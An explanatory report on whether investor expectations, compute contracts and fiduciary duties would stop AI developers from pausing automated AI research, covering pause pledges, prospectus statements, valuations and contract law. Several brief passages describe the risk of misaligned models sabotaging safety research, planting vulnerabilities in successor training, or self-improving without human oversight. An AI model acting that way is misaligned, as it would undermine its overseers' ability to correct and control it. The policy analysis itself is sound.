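# Financing, investor and fiduciary obligations of companies building automated AI researchers, and whether they prevent a pause

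## Automated AI researchers, pause pledges and the money behind them

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can carry out AI research projects on its own, including work on its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to build one, have raised money and ordered computing capacity expecting AI to keep improving quickly. Both have also published pause pledges, which are public statements that a developer will slow or stop development under stated conditions. The automation of AI research is prominent among those conditions. A company that stopped would still have to pay suppliers, repay lenders and answer to shareholders. Whether these obligations would prevent a pause or only make it expensive depends on contracts, corporate law and the intentions of the companies' leaders.

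### What the term covers

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes engineers, who write the code and keep the training running, and researchers, who decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, AI has taken over much of the engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

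Research judgment has been slower to improve. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human's choice 64% of the time, but where that choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product,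 and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so they are better evidence that the models' judgment is improving than of how good it is.

The most advanced form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, but an automated researcher need not go that far. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, and that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until that can be done safely. The strength of a pledge about recursive self-improvement depends on how the company defines the term, and OpenAI has used it inconsistently. In June 2026 the company reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, using the phrase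 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) to mean any AI development that AI speeds up. In September Lehane described agents that do several days of a skilled researcher's work, but wrote that this was not recursive self-improvement.

Developers want automated AI researchers because skilled human researchers are scarce and slow, while developers can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. Anthropic expects that if research were fully automated, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power or the discovery of more efficient methods. OpenAI says it hopes the same labour would go into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

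The speed is also the reason to stop, because research that runs several times faster can produce new capabilities before anyone has worked out how to test or contain the last ones. Anthropic also worries that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated research as something that could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports doubts that self-improvement is near, and Anthropic itself allows that the trend could stall, though it thinks this unlikely.

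### Three things a company could stop

"Pause" can mean at least three things. In a release halt, the company withholds a finished model from customers. In a training halt, it stops training the next model. In a research-automation halt, it stops using AI to do AI research, but its human staff may continue their research and its products stay on sale.

A release halt does little to limit automated research, because that research happens inside the company, which can keep running the unreleased model. A training halt limits it more, but existing models can still design the next run while the company waits. OpenAI carried out a partial training halt in August 2026, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes to the growing risks of the company's newer models. No company is publicly known to have tried a research-automation halt.

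### The pledges in force

The most specific pledge is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Reaching High requires security controls but not a halt. Critical means fully automated AI research and development, which OpenAI would recognise by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months of progress five times as fast as in 2024, so that an improvement as large as the step from its model o1 to its model o3 takes about four weeks. At that point OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical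 standard".

This commitment halts training only until the company has "specified" the safeguards it needs, though elsewhere the framework also requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The cybersecurity threshold has nearly the same wording, and OpenAI has already met it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its coming model Astra, and continued developing the model under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described the stronger safeguards with which the company would release the model. The Critical finding slowed some work and added controls, but it did not keep Astra off the market. Experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI might have crossed its own threshold before acknowledging it.

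The self-improvement threshold has further weaknesses. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the second sign appears too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before it registers. That figure is roughly right, since six months at five times the 2024 pace is two and a half years of progress. The post also points out that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked area in which no outside evaluator tested its model GPT-5.5. The first sign could appear earlier, but OpenAI would also be the one to judge whether it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

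OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

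OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It treats self-improvement as one source of "loss of control". OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and a model whose risk is acceptable may be approved for continued development and internal use. The sections on risk tiers and mitigations contain no instruction to halt development at a self-improvement threshold, so the commitment there is mostly to halt release. However, OpenAI did not withdraw the older halt pledge in its Preparedness Framework. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI therefore maintains the pledge to halt development voluntarily.

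In September Lehane stated the promise more broadly, saying OpenAI "will slow or stop the development or deployment" of any system that it cannot protect well enough, if going ahead would be unacceptably dangerous. That covers both training and release. His sentence about not pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement is the closest OpenAI comes to a pledge on research automation, but its verb is "should". On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Because the proposal is for rules that others would also follow, it does not commit OpenAI to stop before they do.

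Anthropic's pledge to pause is conditional. Its safety policy no longer contains the pause commitment it once did, but the company wrote in its June essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The systems needed to check that rivals had stopped do not yet exist, but Anthropic says it will help build them. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In the essay, Anthropic refers to slowing or pausing "frontier AI development", which best describes a halt to training but could also cover research automation. Anthropic accepts that it could pause alone immediately, but argues that this would mostly change who leads.

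The essay appeared a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of $965 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported suspicions that it was partly meant to stir up excitement. That may be true, but the sentence still commits the company to an expectation about its own conduct under conditions that nobody has met.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, binds nobody to pause, though it is sometimes grouped with these pledges. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,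 signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September he was discussing a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

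The signatories include Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta. Their signatures do not commit either company to any of the three kinds of pause. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously absent.

### Who has a claim on the companies

Anthropic's essay and the employees' letter both give competition as the reason a company would not want to stop alone. Neither mentions contracts, lenders or shareholders. Yet some of these companies spend far more than they earn. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to foreign press reports cited in Liu Xiaojie's (刘晓洁, 2026) article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some shareholders were complaining about slow growth the same week OpenAI announced its training halt.

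Shareholders provide money in return for part ownership and have no right to repayment on a fixed date. Lenders do have that right, and they can attach conditions to a loan. Cloud companies and chipmakers hold compute commitments, which are promises by the AI company to buy or lease computing capacity over several years. Employees are often paid partly in shares, so a pause that lowered the share price would reduce their wealth, and they could leave for a rival that had not paused. Some firms have more than one claim. Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and one of its cloud suppliers, and Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and cloud suppliers to it.

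The decision to pause would fall to the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and has final authority over the company. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the corporation and those it serves. In an ordinary business corporation, that chiefly means the shareholders. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a different purpose, stated in its founding articles as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *An Open Letter*, which quotes those articles and defends the nonprofit's control, argues that building such a system is legally subordinate to that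 purpose.

Fiduciary duties bind the directors and contracts bind the company, so a board can meet its duties in full and still leave the company owing damages to a supplier.

### Bar, exposure or cost

An obligation can constrain a board in three ways. It is a legal bar if it forbids the pause outright, so that a court could order the company to carry on. It is a legal exposure if the board is free to pause but someone could sue over the decision, whether or not they would win. It is a practical disadvantage if the pause gives nobody a legal claim but makes the company lose money or staff, or fall behind rivals. People who say that a company "can't" pause because of its investors often mean that pausing would put it at a practical disadvantage, though their wording suggests a legal bar.

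Whether a company's financing prevents a pause can depend on the kind of pause. Suppose a company has leased a data centre for five years and the lease requires only that it pay the rent. A training halt would not breach the lease as long as the company kept paying, and it could use some of the chips to serve customers. A release halt would leave the rent unchanged but hold back the new product that was meant to help pay it. If the company ran out of money and defaulted, the landlord could sue. The lease itself would come close to legally barring a pause only if it required the company to keep training models. A research-automation halt would leave the chips in use and existing products on sale, so the main harm to the company would be falling behind competitors that kept their automated researchers running.

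## What investors were told about automating AI research

Halting the automation of AI research could also disappoint investors who had paid for faster research. OpenAI has announced dates by which it hopes to automate AI research. Anthropic discussed the subject in the prospectus for its public share offering, and a few start-ups have raised money almost entirely to do this work.

### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

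On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that turned a company with capped returns into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, still controlled by the nonprofit. The same day, it announced two research goals: an "AI research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman also said its infrastructure would total about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity and cost about $1.4 trillion. He described the research dates as internal goals and warned that OpenAI might miss them, so people who bought shares afterwards could expect the company to try to meet them but had no promise that it would succeed.

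The 2026 goal was fairly modest. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, which had interviewed Pachocki, described the planned intern as a system that could take on a few specific research problems by itself. If Lehane's September description of agents doing several days of research work is accurate, OpenAI reached its goal roughly on time, though it had set no public test for what would count as an intern.

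The 2028 goal is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's pledge to halt development at the Critical threshold for self-improvement. An automated researcher working under human supervision might stay below that threshold, but a very successful one might reach it. OpenAI has therefore given investors a target date for a capability close to the one at which it has pledged to stop.

OpenAI has given investors a much smaller figure for compute spending than the earlier $1.4 trillion, apparently without giving up its research goal. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030 and more than $280 billion of revenue in that year. Altman had described the $1.4 trillion as commitments over about eight years, so the two totals cover different periods, and the lower one need not mean that OpenAI cancelled more than half of its plans.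 In September, Lehane repeated the aim of building automated researchers.

OpenAI has not yet had to set all this out in a public prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It filed a confidential draft on June 8, 2026, according to *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was expected in 2027.

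### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day (Ingram 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*).

Some readers of the prospectus concluded that these investors were betting on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic's "core business plan" is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, similarly concluded that Anthropic presents rapid self-improvement as essential because of its competitors and China.

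Anthropic had used the phrase "closing the loop" in its June essay for the last stage in a timeline of how the company builds Claude. At that stage, agents can build and train models themselves, and Claude continuously improves later versions of Claude. Anthropic dated the stage "20XX?", a much less specific date than March 2028.

The prospectus supports part of Mowshowitz's reading. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research", which includes safety research. The quote comes from the risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong. Anthropic also warns there that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Carpenter quotes a related warning that flaws could end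 up "compounding across successive versions of Claude models". Investors have therefore been told that automated research is already part of how Anthropic makes its product.

In the amendment of November 2, Anthropic went further and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The estimate concerned future models, and Anthropic said that none of its current models had met the definition.

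Anthropic also seems to have described a risk as hypothetical and later admitted that it had occurred. Carpenter quotes a warning that the company might notice a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened. The amendment added that Anthropic had already failed to spot such an acceleration in time, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

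It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. A company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, and 凤凰网 reports that sceptics also see a prospectus as an advertisement, in which a warning about extremely powerful models may attract buyers. But advertising does not easily explain why a company would admit that its management overlooked a change in its own rate of progress.

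According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), Anthropic said in the amendment that it does not anticipate being able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control of the process. The "core business plan" reading therefore goes too far in equating the plan with full recursive self-improvement. If the business depended on Claude building its successors alone, Anthropic would have told investors that it did not expect to be able to carry out its own plan safely. The filing fits better with a plan to have AI do more and more of the research under human supervision.

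Anthropic is legally required to weigh a still broader purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the public benefit on the cover as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A board could cite that purpose to justify either automating research or stopping.

The claim about rivals matters more to the question of a pause than the label does. If Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without AI-driven research, then by its own account unilaterally halting research automation would damage its business. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace its development unless the rest of the industry does too, which matches the conditional pledge in the June essay. Investors could therefore have foreseen a coordinated pause, but they had much less reason to expect a unilateral one.

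### Start-ups with little else to sell

Investors in some younger companies are paying mostly for automated AI research. Recursive Superintelligence, led by former Salesforce chief scientist Richard Socher, wants to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that the company had raised at least $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, from backers including Nvidia and GV, a venture capital firm owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

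The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence aims to have AI design better chips, on which developers can then train better AI. This would automate one part of AI development, but not the choice of experiments or the training of models. The company's founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, previously developed AI for designing chips at Google. In January 2026, Ricursive announced $300 million of new funding at a valuation of $4 billion. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led the round, and Sequoia and Nvidia's investment arm took part.

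Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a less clear case. It has said that its first product will be safe superintelligence. Its investors include Alphabet and Nvidia, and Rolfes lists it at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue. Investors are clearly paying for future research, but SSI has not said publicly that AI will do that research.

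These start-ups have raised far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, but a halt to automating AI research would affect them more directly. Recursive Superintelligence would have to suspend the work it raised money to do, while Anthropic could stop using Claude for research and still sell it.

### How much the valuations depend on it

*Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), written in September about a leaked draft, argues that buying Anthropic's shares makes sense only for someone who believes the company is about to win a race to superintelligence. It cites a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 and planned spending of $518 billion.

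The loss is weaker evidence than it looks. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, attributes about $34 billion of it to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Their value rose on paper because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable.

Anthropic also has a large business selling its current models. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About 83% of the 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Claude can be useful to all these customers even if Anthropic doesn't automate its own research.

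A rough calculation separates the value of these sales from the value of future growth. Suppose a company's revenue grows only 3% a year from its latest annual rate, and the company eventually keeps 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, the cash left after costs and investment. At a discount rate of 12%, the business is worth its annual free cash flow divided by 0.09, the discount rate minus the growth rate. Rolfes uses these percentages for Anthropic. They are generous to a company that made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

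| Company | Valuation in June 2026 | Annual revenue rate | Value of present sales | Share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $67.8 billion | $226–264 billion | 23–27% |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $26.8 billion | $89–104 billion | 10–12% |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | $18–21 billion | 13–16% |
| SSI | $32 billion | none | none | 0% |

Anthropic's annual revenue rate is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, and OpenAI's is its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four. PitchBook estimated the rate for Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses.

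On these assumptions, present sales support about a quarter of Anthropic's valuation and about a tenth of OpenAI's. The rest depends on growth, but not all of that growth has to come from automated research. More businesses could adopt models like today's, and human researchers could keep improving them. Investors in Databricks are also paying mostly for growth, and nobody values it for its progress towards an automated AI researcher. At most, then, about three quarters of Anthropic's valuation rests on automated research, and the true share could be far lower. Rolfes's scenarios vary margins and revenue but include no separate value for automated research.

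Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to seven times its revenue rate in the third quarter, or growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year. Anthropic grew by 47% in that quarter, but Rolfes notes that no software company has kept up the required pace at such a scale. Investors could justify the same valuation by expecting this growth to come from AI speeding up research or from strong demand for AI.

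However, sales of current models depend partly on research. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research and development in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion (Garfinkle 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*). Customers notice when a rival's models are better. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its disappointing models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Rolfes puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, although customers who have built Claude into their systems are slower to leave. A training halt of a few weeks would probably have little effect on sales, but Anthropic could lose existing customers if the halt lasted a year.

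### What a year's delay would do to the price

The same assumptions give an estimate of what investors would lose if a pause delayed Anthropic's growth. With revenue of $400 billion in 2030, near the middle of PitchBook's range, and a free cash flow margin of 32.5%, Anthropic would have $130 billion of free cash flow that year, growing by 3% a year afterward. For simplicity, the estimate excludes any cash flow before 2030.

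At a discount rate of 12%, that stream is worth $130 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about $1,444 billion, at the end of 2029. Discounting that back three and a half years to mid-2026 gives $1,444 billion ÷ 1.12^3.5, or about $971 billion, which is very close to the actual valuation.

Suppose everything arrives a year late, so that Anthropic reaches $400 billion of revenue in 2031. Discounting for one more year at 12% lowers the value from $971 billion to about $867 billion, so investors lose $104 billion, or 10.7%. The percentage depends only on the discount rate and the length of the delay. A three-month delay would cost investors 2.8%, and a full year's delay at a 20% discount rate would cost them 16.7%.

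This is a large sum, but it would not destroy the company. In PitchBook's pessimistic case, with a gross margin below 35% and slower revenue growth, Anthropic's value drops by 70% to 81%. Shareholders who bought at $965 billion had already accepted much larger risks than a year's delay.

The example leaves out two costs. Anthropic would keep paying for compute during the delay, and it has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It might also lose customers to rivals. If the delay left Anthropic's revenue 20% lower in every later year, the total loss would rise from 10.7% to 28.6%, or about $278 billion. In this example, losing customers costs more than the delay itself, which helps to explain why Anthropic is more willing to pause if its rivals do too. A coordinated pause would still delay revenue, but it would remove much of the risk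 that customers leave for a company that kept going.

### Explicit, implied and absent ties

OpenAI has explicitly tied itself to automated research by announcing a date for an automated AI researcher. Recursive Superintelligence has also made the tie explicit, as has Ricursive Intelligence within the narrower field of chip design. Anthropic belongs in this group because it has told investors that its models increasingly perform its research and may soon speed it up dramatically, though it has set no date and says that people must remain in charge.

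At SSI, the tie between funding and automated research is only implied. A company with no revenue and a goal as ambitious as superintelligence would have good reason to automate its research, but SSI has not promised investors that it will. The implied ties at Alphabet and Meta are weaker. Alphabet has reported using AI to speed up the training of its Gemini models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its systems improve themselves. But both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they could stop automating research without losing the income that pays for it.

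Databricks has no apparent tie to automating AI research. It is a software business that already generates cash, and investors value it at about 25 times its annual revenue, a higher multiple than Anthropic's in June.

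## Compute contracts and what a pause would cost

A company that paused would still owe money for computing capacity it had ordered years in advance. Anthropic has about $900 billion of such commitments, and OpenAI has announced contracts worth more than $700 billion. None of the published terms requires either company to train models with the capacity, but many require payment even if the chips sit idle.

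### How a compute contract works

Anthropic's contract with Microsoft followed the usual steps. Anthropic reserved the capacity by signing in November 2025, and the contract period began a year later. In between, Microsoft had to find buildings, electricity and chips, or rent them from other companies.

Suppliers often borrow to pay for this, and their lenders want to know that a customer will cover the loan. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and counts OpenAI among its customers, said in its 2025 prospectus that customers typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance. CoreWeave also borrows against the contracts, so it can't easily release a customer whose plans change.

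The capacity arrives in blocks, and a supplier earns the money only as it builds, powers and hands over each one, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contract is take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033, an average of about $6.7 billion a year.

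Unlike some contracts, this one does not let the customer leave early for a termination fee. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel only for a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for blocks that Microsoft never delivers. If Anthropic left for any other reason, it would in effect have to pay whatever remains of the minimum.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon have a similar arrangement, called a "true-up" payment. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, subject to some exceptions. For example, if it had bought only $100 billion of capacity from Google by July 2033, against a minimum of $121.3 billion, it would owe another $21.3 billion. The published minimum covers the whole contract, so if Google checks the total only at the end, Anthropic could buy less during a one-year halt and catch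 up later. Annual minimums, if the contract has them, would prevent that.

The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic cannot cancel them before early 2027, but after that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. The monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, so the notice period works like a termination fee of about $9.3 billion. The arrangement grew out of a smaller deal in May 2026. That deal cost $1.25 billion a month and had the same notice period, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026).

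### What Anthropic has signed

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
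| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | not published | varies; Anthropic can leave the Nscale deal in some circumstances |
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161 billion | five years | not published |
| Operators of Anthropic's own data centers | $125.2 billion | five years | not published |
| Google and others (more TPU capacity) | $125–150 billion, estimated | delivery 2028 to 2031 | amount depends on delivery and deployment |

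The minimums in the table for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion, are firm commitments. The SpaceX figure is a maximum that Anthropic would reach only if it kept the contract for its full term, and the last row is an estimate of what future deliveries might cost.

Press totals differ mostly because journalists counted different commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the $125–150 billion estimate to $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 and 2027, for a total of $542–567 billion. The $417 billion cannot include every agreement, because *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases alone. Adding the Broadcom leases and the estimate to Kahn's figure gives $761–786 billion, close to the totals of roughly $800 billion that Parekh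 and Mowshowitz reported in late October.

The $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment comes from Anthropic's own table of purchase commitments and leases. It leaves out the $125–150 billion estimate but includes many leases that the earlier press totals omitted. By June 30, Anthropic had already signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out. The Broadcom leases are only about half of that, and the leases for Anthropic's own data centers came later.

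The cloud contracts come to about $482 billion after an increase in the Google minimum. Adding $321.4 billion of leases signed by June and $125.2 billion signed afterwards gives $928 billion, about 4% more than the total in Anthropic's table. Anthropic may have left out part of the SpaceX contracts because it can cancel them, or some deals may appear in two of the counts.

A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. Adding the estimate for future TPU capacity would bring it to $1.03–1.05 trillion, so Anthropic may eventually spend more than even the largest headline figure. If it left the SpaceX contracts early, however, it would owe less than that figure.

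Only part of this money is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 30 at $70.7 billion, and by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

As of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, which is 1.2% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

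### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI has not published a comparable list. The amounts below come from company announcements and suppliers' filings between March 2025 and February 2026, and may have changed since.

| Supplier | Announced amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | more than $300 billion | about five years |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not announced |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over seven years and $100 billion over eight |
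| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | three orders, the last ending in May 2031 |
| Cerebras | more than $10 billion | through 2028 |

The OpenAI contracts total about $720 billion. This is more than the $600 billion that OpenAI told investors it expected to spend by 2030, but some of the contracts run beyond that year. The total is also less certain than Anthropic's figure, because CoreWeave's filings give only maximum amounts, and the announcements from Microsoft and Amazon do not include what OpenAI would owe if it used less compute than it contracted for.

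OpenAI's other large deals are less like debts. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, but Nvidia later warned its investors that the two might never reach a final agreement. OpenAI's deals with Broadcom and AMD set targets in gigawatts, with no published minimum payment. These plans help explain why the $1.4 trillion Altman once announced was so much larger than the contracts.

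### What the law does when a company stops

A company that stopped training but kept paying would not be in breach of its compute contracts. Legal questions arise if it also wants to stop paying.

A paused company would probably look first for a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from doing what it promised. A voluntary pause is unlikely to qualify, because the board chose it and stopping training doesn't prevent the company from making its payments.

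American courts tend to read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator of a roller-skating rink that could no longer get the insurance its lease required, because the clause did not cover this. An earlier New York case, *407 East 61st Garage v. Savoy Fifth Avenue* (1968), is closer to a pause. A hotel that was losing money closed, and the garage that served its guests sued. The court held that financial difficulty, even to the point of bankruptcy, did not excuse the hotel, but it left open whether the hotel had ever promised the garage that it would stay in business. AI companies may have chosen another state's law for their contracts, but courts across the United States take a similar general approach.

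A company would have a better argument for being excused from its compute contracts if a government ordered the halt. Even then, many force majeure clauses do not excuse payments, and a company barred only from training could still use the chips to serve customers.

If the company did refuse to pay, the normal remedy would be damages. Suppose it owed $100 million for a block of chips and the supplier rented the same chips to someone else for $70 million. A court would normally award the supplier about the $30 million it lost, adjusted for costs. The supplier also has to make a reasonable effort to find another customer. It could claim more if it had enough spare capacity to serve both customers, because it would then have lost a sale, but that is hard to argue while chips are scarce.

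This reduction might not help a company that keeps its contract and leaves the chips idle. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court treated a take-or-pay clause in a gas contract as giving the buyer two ways to perform, by taking the gas or by paying for it. On that view, the payment is a price rather than damages, and the supplier may not have to give credit for what it earns elsewhere. In New York, a commercial landlord likewise has no general duty to look for a new tenant.

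In practice, the two sides would probably negotiate. When demand for gas fell in the 1980s, American pipeline companies faced enormous take-or-pay claims and settled most of them for a fraction of the amount claimed. A cloud company with a waiting list would have good reason to take capacity back.

A court is very unlikely to order a company to use the capacity it has contracted for. Courts generally order a party to perform only when money would not be an adequate remedy, and a cloud supplier wants money from its customer. The British House of Lords went further in *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), refusing to make a supermarket stay open even though its lease expressly required it. Compute contracts therefore do not legally prevent any of the three kinds of pause, but the company risks legal liability if it stops paying and bears a practical cost if it keeps paying.

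### What a one-year training halt would cost

A pause costs the company what it pays for idle computing capacity, minus whatever it recovers by using that capacity for something else, plus the profit on any lost sales.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. At that rate, it would have revenue of $46.4 billion and spend $22.4 billion on compute over a full year.

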